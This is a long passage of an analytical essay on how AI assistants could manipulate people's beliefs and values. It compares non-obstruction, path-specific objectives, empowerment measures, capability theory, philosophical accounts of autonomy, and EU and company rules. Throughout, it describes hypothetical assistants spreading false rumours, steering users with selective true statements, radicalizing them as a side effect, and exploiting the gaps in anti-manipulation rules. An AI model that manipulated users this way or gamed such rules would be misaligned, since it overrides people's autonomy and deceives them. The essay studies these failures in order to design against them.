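But non-obstruction also forbids some honest influence. Suppose the assistant had only recommended a good book, and Beth had decided after reading it that philosophy deserved more of her time. Her original goal would again do worse with the assistant switched on. To permit the book and forbid the treatment, the assistant would have to know which changes of mind were legitimate. Turner credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing that the strongest protection against manipulation requires knowledge of human values. Under non-obstruction,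 this is because the assistant has to know what sort of persuasion serves each goal.

A critic of the idea showed that it can also stop an assistant from giving useful information. Suppose people aren't sure whether they want P or Q, and are following a plan that is ideal for Q but achieves only 40 per cent as much for P. The assistant knows a plan that is 99 per cent as good for Q and far better for P. Telling people about it would slightly reduce what they achieve for Q, so the assistant has to keep quiet. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. A margin of 2 per cent would let the assistant describe the better plan, but it would also let the assistant manipulate people freely so long as no goal lost more than 2 per cent.

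Non-obstruction requires only that the assistant do no worse than life without it. Turner points out that if people would otherwise switch on a different AI that destroys the world, almost nothing counts as obstruction. Similarly, if Bob would have spent his evenings watching recommended videos until he became a conspiracy theorist, non-obstruction permits the assistant to convert him itself, since the result is no worse than the alternative. Harms's similarity factor would even give the assistant a reason to convert him.

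Turner meant non-obstruction as a way of understanding why people want corrigible AI. He didn't propose it as a rule for training one, and he says the comparison would be extremely hard to compute.

### No credit for changed minds

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the motive to influence people's values without deciding which values are good. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example.

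It isn't enough to leave preferences out of the reward. The capacity score in the example of the settled post never mentions them, yet the assistant gains by changing them because they affect which job the person takes. Farquhar and colleagues draw the causes and effects as a diagram with arrows. The agent has an incentive to control something whenever a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. They then cut the arrows leading into the delicate part. In practice, this means calculating the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action:

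Score of an action = the reward if the agent takes the action but the delicate part develops as under the default

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route.

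Applied to the settled post, the method holds the chance that the person prefers the open position at 0.1, whatever the assistant says.

| What the assistant does | Summed capacity | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 1.3 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Frankly describes the open position | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Spreads the false rumour | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Adds a second option inside the settled post | 2.2 | 2.2 |
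| Removes the settled post | 3.0 | 3.0 |

One advantage is that the assistant no longer has a motive to spread the rumour. Another is that it still has a reason to improve the job the person will probably take. It would lose that reason if the designer measured capacity only once, at the start.

But removing the post now has the highest score, because persuasion no longer adds to the score and coercion is the best remaining way to raise capacity. Non-obstruction would rule that out, so a designer might want to combine it with this protection.

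The assistant also gets no reward for the frank description, because the calculation treats beliefs as part of the delicate state and ignores any gain from changing them. A designer who wanted to reward the assistant for informing people could protect only their desires and leave their beliefs open to influence. But the assistant would then again be rewarded for the false rumour, which works by changing what the person believes about the employer.

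Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a reward for each click, and users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. An ordinary system gradually made users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed users' tastes somewhat. An accurate system changes them faster because it keeps showing users the same topics.

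An assistant with no motive to change someone's values can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part, here the person's values, is also "stable", meaning that careless influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions. That is less convincing for someone who talks to the same assistant every day for years. Farquhar and colleagues also describe how stability could fail if the content that most interests a person, given their present views, would also radicalize them. A system designed only to interest that person would then radicalize them without aiming to.

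The agent also adapts to its own accidents. If the person has already fallen into the river, even because the agent bumped into them by mistake, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues often count this flexibility as an advantage, and it probably is one in the case of ice cream. But by the same logic, a recommender that had accidentally turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would then serve him conspiracy videos.

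### Which influences count as normal?

The default in a path-specific objective, inaction in Harms's formula and the switched-off assistant in Turner's condition all serve as a baseline, an account of how the person's values would have developed without the influence in question. Turner's channel from dispositions needs a baseline too, because the designer has to pick a moment at which the person's dispositions still count as their own.

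Part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe the baseline, because a person either had the assistant or didn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't generally identify the effects their method needs, so a designer has to simulate the person or make further assumptions. They suggest three approximations: simulating a default policy that people trust, writing a rule for how preferences usually change, or freezing preferences as they are now. In the recommender test, all three reduced drift by similar amounts. The trusted policy in that test was to recommend articles at random, which would not be a sensible standard for a tutor or doctor.

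Even with a perfect simulation, someone would have to choose which baseline to simulate. Suppose an assistant tutors a sixteen-year-old in history for two years, and he cares mostly about football. Two possible baselines would both make the assistant act in ways a parent wouldn't want from a tutor. If the baseline is no assistant, and he would have spent the time watching conspiracy videos, the assistant would have to leave him with a conspiracy theorist's values. If the baseline is his present preferences, it would have to plan as though he will still care mostly about football at eighteen.

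*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with a reference policy. A limit on the total shift would catch an assistant that changed Alice's views ten percentage points at a time. According to the paper, the right reference might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

A human tutor is a much better standard for the sixteen-year-old because it allows for the changes that education is supposed to produce. But one good tutor might leave him a socialist, another might leave him a conservative, and a third might persuade him to give up football for archival research. A designer could average over many tutors, but choosing which ones to include would mean deciding what kinds of influence on a teenager are acceptable, and that decision can't be derived from the formula.

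A reader of Harms's essay suggested something similar for individual requests. When someone asks to learn about philosophy, the assistant should exert about as much influence as is typical of the various ways it could carry out that request. Harms liked the idea but worried about how an assistant might use this allowance. Suppose a propagandist rewards AIs for giving their users certain beliefs. Because the proposal limits the amount of influence but not its purpose, the assistant could teach a dull course that hardly changed anyone's mind and use the rest of its allowance to instill those beliefs and earn the reward.

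Harms thinks that training an AI on carefully chosen examples of good conduct would probably work better than approximating any of his formulas. Another reader objected that the examples might mix several ideas of what manipulation is, so which one the AI learned would be a matter of luck. Harms replied that he would start with a small set of familiar tasks, work out as fully as possible what manipulation would look like in each, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. That seems feasible for booking a flight or explaining algebra. But an AI trained this way would at first have to stay out of conversations about careers, relationships and politics, where people's values are most likely to change.

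## Is forming one's own values a capacity, or does it need a separate rule?

An assistant can avoid manipulating people about careers and politics by staying out of those conversations, but then it can't help with them. Designers who want it to take part have two broad choices. They can count the ability to form one's own values among the capacities the assistant protects, so that manipulating someone lowers the assistant's score. Or they can keep a simpler measure of capacity and forbid the assistant to raise it by certain means.

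### Practical reason

The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, counts reflection as a capacity. It judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they feel. *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2007) lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, control over one's environment, and practical reason, which is the ability to form a conception of what is good and to think critically about how to plan one's life.

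Unlike a list of this kind, empowerment is measured in bits and counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so a new brand of toothpaste adds as much as a new profession. Nussbaum made a similar complaint about Sen's appeals to freedom in general. Some freedoms are trivial and some are bad, so somebody has to say which ones deserve protection.

The capabilities on the list also don't add up to a single total. London and Heidari (2023) express this mathematically in *Beneficent Intelligence* by rating each way of living open to a person on how far it gives them each basic capability, and setting a minimum for each capability. The person has "real freedom" if at least one way of living within their reach meets every minimum. Any interaction that leaves them without such an option is impermissible, whatever else it gives them.

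Suppose each capability is scored from 0 to 10, with a required minimum of 4. An assistant isolates someone and feeds them propaganda until their practical reason falls to 2 in every life they could lead. It also makes them rich, which raises their control over their environment from 5 to 10. A measure that added up the scores would count that gain of 5 against the loss. Under London and Heidari's condition, a gain in one capability can't make up for pushing another below the minimum, so the assistant has acted impermissibly.

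### Bits for beliefs and values

*Constructive Alignment* broadens the concept of empowerment. According to the paper, a person's empowerment can't be judged by their external circumstances alone, because an assistant also affects what they believe and want. When the assistant is unsure of someone's preferences, or when those preferences conflict or keep changing, it should preserve the person's ability to shape their own future, including their ability to change their beliefs and values.

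The paper gives no formula for this, but one way to do it is to add a person's beliefs and values to the outcomes that channel capacity counts:

Widened empowerment = the maximum of I(A; X, B, θ) over all ways of choosing A

Here X is the later state of the world, and B and θ are the person's beliefs and values at that time. Suppose someone can reach any of eight situations over the next year and, by choosing what to read and whom to talk to, any of four outlooks on life. If every combination is possible, their widened empowerment is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. An assistant that permanently limits them to one outlook reduces it to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

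But the assistant can offset this loss. If it locks in the person's outlook but also gives them 32 situations to choose from, the score returns to 5 bits, and with 33 it is higher than before. Under this formula, enough money or mobility can make up for a closed mind. A separate minimum for practical reason prevents that trade-off.

The paper's condition about uncertainty creates another difficulty. The assistant is supposed to protect people's flexibility more when it is less sure what they want. The more thoroughly it indoctrinates people into single-mindedness, the more easily it can tell what they want, and the less reason it has to keep their minds open afterwards.

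### A good reasoner on a bad day

Even a perfect measure of practical reason would miss a lot of manipulation, because someone can get around a person's ability to reason without weakening it. Suppose an assistant spends four days teaching a man to spot loaded questions, false choices and misleading percentages, then on the fifth day sells him a useless insurance policy with a trick it hasn't taught him. The assistant has manipulated him, even though by any sensible test he reasons better at the end of the week than at the beginning.

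Janice, who cancelled her trip to New York because of her father's reproaches, is in much the same position. She could form a conception of the good both before and after that weekend.

A defender of the wider measure could reply that the man lacked the ability when it counted, since he couldn't think properly about that policy on that day. This is fair, but it changes what the designer has to measure. Somebody now has to decide whether the sales pitch interfered with his thinking, which is the question that accounts of manipulation try to answer. It also brings back the problem of long lists, because if the score covers every decision he will make this year, spoiling one of them barely lowers the score.

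### The pacifist

A wider measure can also wrongly count conviction as incapacity. Suppose a woman has thought about war for thirty years and is a pacifist. If no book could change her mind, an assistant could raise her score by 1 bit by making her so unsure that her view would depend on the next book she read.

Being able to revise a view is different from being likely to. A designer might try to capture the difference by asking whether the person's beliefs follow the evidence. Suppose two people give to a charity that has an even chance of being fraudulent. The first would find out and stop giving if it were a fraud. The second believes whichever leaflet she read last, and the leaflets are as likely to praise a fraud as an honest charity. If the designer measures how much information passes from the facts to each donor's belief, the first donor scores 1 bit and the second scores zero, although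 the second changes her mind far more often.

This works for the charity because the channel can start with a fact. For the pacifist, the designer would need to know which considerations ought to change a person's mind about war, and an assistant scored using those considerations would protect her ability to reach the designer's conclusions.

Setting a minimum for practical reason works better in her case. She can plainly reflect on her life, so she is above the minimum, and the assistant gains nothing by unsettling her. But it also loses nothing by lowering someone's practical reason from 9 to 6, if 6 is still above the minimum. Raising the minimum to 9 wouldn't help much, because many tired and worried people would be below it before the assistant said anything. A minimum therefore removes the motive to make people waver that maximizing openness creates, but it lets the assistant manipulate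 anyone who reasons tolerably well.

### How the person got there

Some philosophers think no improvement to the measure could be enough, because autonomy depends on a person's history. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), argued roughly that a desire is someone's own only if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect without interference, since a person under hypnosis might approve of anything.

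If Christman is right, even the most detailed measure of someone's present abilities can't be enough. It would give Ann and the new Beth the same number, because they differ only in their pasts.

An assistant has an advantage here because it can keep a record of everything it said. A designer could have it show people how their views had changed over a year of conversations, along with the passages that seem to have mattered, and ask whether they object. Some people would object. For example, a man might discover that he had stopped seeing his brother after the assistant made forty small remarks about the brother's character. He might well object to how that happened, even if he could have defended the decision the day before he learned this.

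Beth wouldn't object, because the psychologists also changed the values she would use to judge the treatment. Christman requires reflection to be free of interference partly to deal with cases like hers. But to apply that requirement, somebody has to decide that the treatment spoiled her reflection, while an inspiring teacher would have improved it.

### Standing behind one's desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known alternative in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He observed that people have desires about which of their desires should move them. He compared two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it would stop controlling him, so he acts against what he really wants when he takes the drug. The other is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. This second addict endorses what he does, and on Frankfurt's view it doesn't matter how he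 came to be like that.

The argument for ignoring how people came to hold their values has some force, because nobody chooses their first values. People get them from parents, schools and accidents, and later approve or reject them using other values they didn't choose either. If a value had to be chosen to count as a person's own, nobody would have any values of their own.

This may correctly describe who somebody now is, but it would be dangerous for an assistant to maximize it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes several limits, including one on a related quantity, the conflict an assistant may cause between layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants up to lasting values. One measure it suggests is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two layers favor the same actions and at most 1 bit when they favor entirely different ones.

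Suppose a man would keep watching videos tonight with probability 0.9 if he acted on his wants, and 0.1 if he acted on his values. The divergence between the two is about 0.53 bits. It falls to zero if the assistant helps him to want what he values, or if it persuades him that watching videos all night is a fine way to live. The paper recommends bringing lower-level goals into line with a person's deeper commitments, but the divergence is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish between changing his wants and changing his values. An assistant that maximized agreement between wants and values would turn an unwilling addict into a willing one whenever that was easier than curing him.

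The paper also limits how much a person may regret what happened, judged by their final preferences. The new Beth has no regrets, so this limit would allow what was done to her. A separate limit on how far an assistant may shift someone's preferences might rule it out, if the designer set that limit low enough.

The dispute between Christman and Frankfurt matters less for an assistant than it does in philosophy. Frankfurt's theory applies to a person who already exists, but an assistant has to decide before it influences anybody. At that point there is only one Beth to consult, and she doesn't want to give up the rest of her life for philosophy. Both theories allow the same practical advice, which is to ask her. People often give permission informally, for example by asking for the best arguments against something they believe. But a requirement to get permission is a rule about how the assistant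 behaves, not a level of ability in the person.

### Assistance and its failures

London and Heidari define assistance by capabilities and then describe five ways it can fail: unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. They regard each one as "an independent moral wrong". Their framework shows fairly precisely how much a good measure of capacity can prevent and what still needs a separate rule.

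London and Heidari begin with everything a person could do and be, given their resources, their own characteristics and the society they live in. One of these possible lives counts among the person's best if no other available life is better by the person's own values. Several can qualify, because London and Heidari don't assume that people can rank a good career against a good family on one scale. An interaction is permissible only if, for each of those best lives, the person can still reach one at least as good. It counts as assistance if it also makes a better life available.

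London and Heidari's account handles lies about options better than channel capacity does, because it treats information as a resource, like money. Someone who is tricked into believing that door 2 is bricked up has lost a resource they need to reach room 2. If their best life depends on getting there, the lie is impermissible on their account.

It does less well with lies that help. Suppose the teacher who manipulates a student into a useful class does it by lying. The student can still reach every life that was open before, and some better ones, so by the formal definition the teacher has assisted. London and Heidari would object for another reason. They accept paternalism towards a competent adult only under four conditions:

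- The helper knows what the person would choose after informed reflection.
- The person is missing some fact that would lead them to choose it.
- There is no way to tell them in the circumstances.
- The means are in proportion to what is at stake.

Their example is someone who pulls a distracted friend off the wrong train just before it leaves. The teacher had weeks to explain, so the lie fails the third condition. Telling a man who confuses left and right that his room is on the left also fails it, if there is time to sort out the confusion. Lying to the two farmers about each other's plans fails it too, if it would be enough to tell them truthfully that each is willing to save water if the other does. Each of these lies leaves people able to do more, but the fact that the truth was available counts against it.

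Someone in desperate need may freely accept an unfair, exploitative offer, with full information, and be better off for it. London and Heidari still describe this as a loss of capability, because Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes being treated as a person of equal worth. Manipulation could count as a loss of capability for the same reason. But nobody can measure whether a person is "able to be treated as an equal" without first deciding which treatment is unequal, so this approach would build the rule into the list rather than remove the need for it.

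London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. The dean's treatment meets their formal conditions because it leaves Beth every life that was open to her before. They define domination as making someone do what another person wants regardless of how it fits their own values. The treatment doesn't clearly count as domination, because the work fits Beth's values very well afterward. To prevent this kind of change, a designer would have to add a rule, perhaps that the assistant may not set out to change what someone values unless they have asked it to.

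London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and they don't want anybody to turn its conditions into code and automate compliance. They do suggest some uses for consent, such as software that a person sets up while sober to stop them from sending messages when drunk. Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order unhealthy food is similar. A rule can permit such restrictions because she asked for them, whereas a measure of capacity reflects only that she has fewer meals to choose from.

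### Maximizing up to the line

Under a rule of this kind, the assistant excludes every option that uses forbidden means, then chooses whichever remaining option raises capacity most. Unlike a penalty subtracted from an option's score, the rule can't be outweighed by a large enough gain in capacity.

In the example of the settled post, spreading a false rumour about the employer scored highest, then removing the post, then describing the alternative frankly, then doing nothing. A rule against deception excludes the rumour. London and Heidari's condition about best lives excludes removing the post for anyone whose best life includes that post. The frank description is then the highest-scoring option left, which seems a good result.

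But there are more than four things the assistant could say. Suppose it tells the person only true things about the two jobs, choosing those that favour the open position, and this makes the person 80 per cent likely to take it. The score is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 bits, against 2.5 for the frank description. If the rule forbids false statements but not omissions, the assistant will choose the selective account. The objective still rewards steering, so the assistant will look for the most effective steering that the rule allows, much as the booking assistant did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

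In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would change the target as well as the limits. They argue that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. They argue mainly against the view that a machine should satisfy preferences, but the argument applies to maximizing capacity too. People expect a good doctor to give competent help within the limits of the job, not to maximize their satisfaction or their options. Those limits differ between a doctor, a tutor and a salesman.

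### The rules so far

The European Union already has a rule against manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Their aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour. And they must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a compliance guide, adds that the techniques must distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to decide. The amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) bans AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but leaves the wording on manipulation unchanged.

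The Act borrows from several accounts of manipulation. Subliminal techniques are the textbook case of bypassing reason, and deceptive techniques are trickery. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the target as influence that people don't notice, which is close to the idea of hidden influence. It also explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. Because an effect is enough, the law avoids the philosophers' argument about whether a machine can have intentions.

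The Act's harm condition excludes harmless manipulation, which most philosophers think can still be wrong. The condition also limits what the Act could do about an empowerment maximizer. The false rumour about the employer is deceptive and changes what the person does, but they end up with eight careers open to them instead of none, so a regulator might find it hard to show significant harm. The law is weakest against manipulation that leaves people with more options, which is the kind this assistant would have most reason to practise.

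The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, told Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It allowed appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. This combines the idea of bypassing with something like Noggle's view that an emotion should fit the facts. The constitution also said that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Janice's father would pass this test for hidden influence because he made no secret of what he was doing, so the rest of the rule would have to exclude his conduct.

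OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said in February 2025 that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It counted psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of doing so. This is closer to Gorin's account, in which a person can manipulate with true statements and the motive matters. The rule covers the selective description of the two jobs if keeping people's options open counts as the assistant's own agenda. It is less clear whether the rule covers the teacher, who lied for the student's sake. Neither company's passage requires evidence of significant harm, so both rules cover more than the Act does.

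### Forbidding what nobody can define

An obvious objection to all such rules is that philosophers haven't agreed on what manipulation is, so a company that tells its assistant not to manipulate people has no settled definition to rely on. Cohen suspects that philosophers will never agree.

London and Heidari admit that scholars disagree about the boundaries of deception, exploitation and related concepts, but argue that their model still explains what is wrong in a significant number of cases. That seems right, and the point holds beyond their model. On nearly every account of manipulation, a salesman who lies about the price of a bicycle is manipulating his customer. We can forbid that lie without a complete theory of manipulation, just as a court can find that someone drove unreasonably fast without a complete theory of reasonableness.

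European lawmakers have taken roughly this approach, naming clear cases of both forbidden and permitted influence. The regulator's examples of forbidden systems include chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves. *Recital 29* of the AI Act says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* adds that officials should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because breaking them can cost a company 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

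Banning only the clear cases of manipulation is a good policy for people, since most of them aren't looking for the most effective trick the rules allow. It works less well for a system that learns to maximize a score. If steering people's choices raises the score, training will push the assistant out of the clear cases and into doubtful ones, such as flattery, convenient defaults and true but one-sided advice, where philosophers disagree and the rule gives the least guidance. A designer can extend the ban to those cases, but the assistant will then have to be careful even about praising a good speech or recommending a pension. The alternative is to choose an objective that doesn't reward steering, so that the rule only has to cover the cases that remain.
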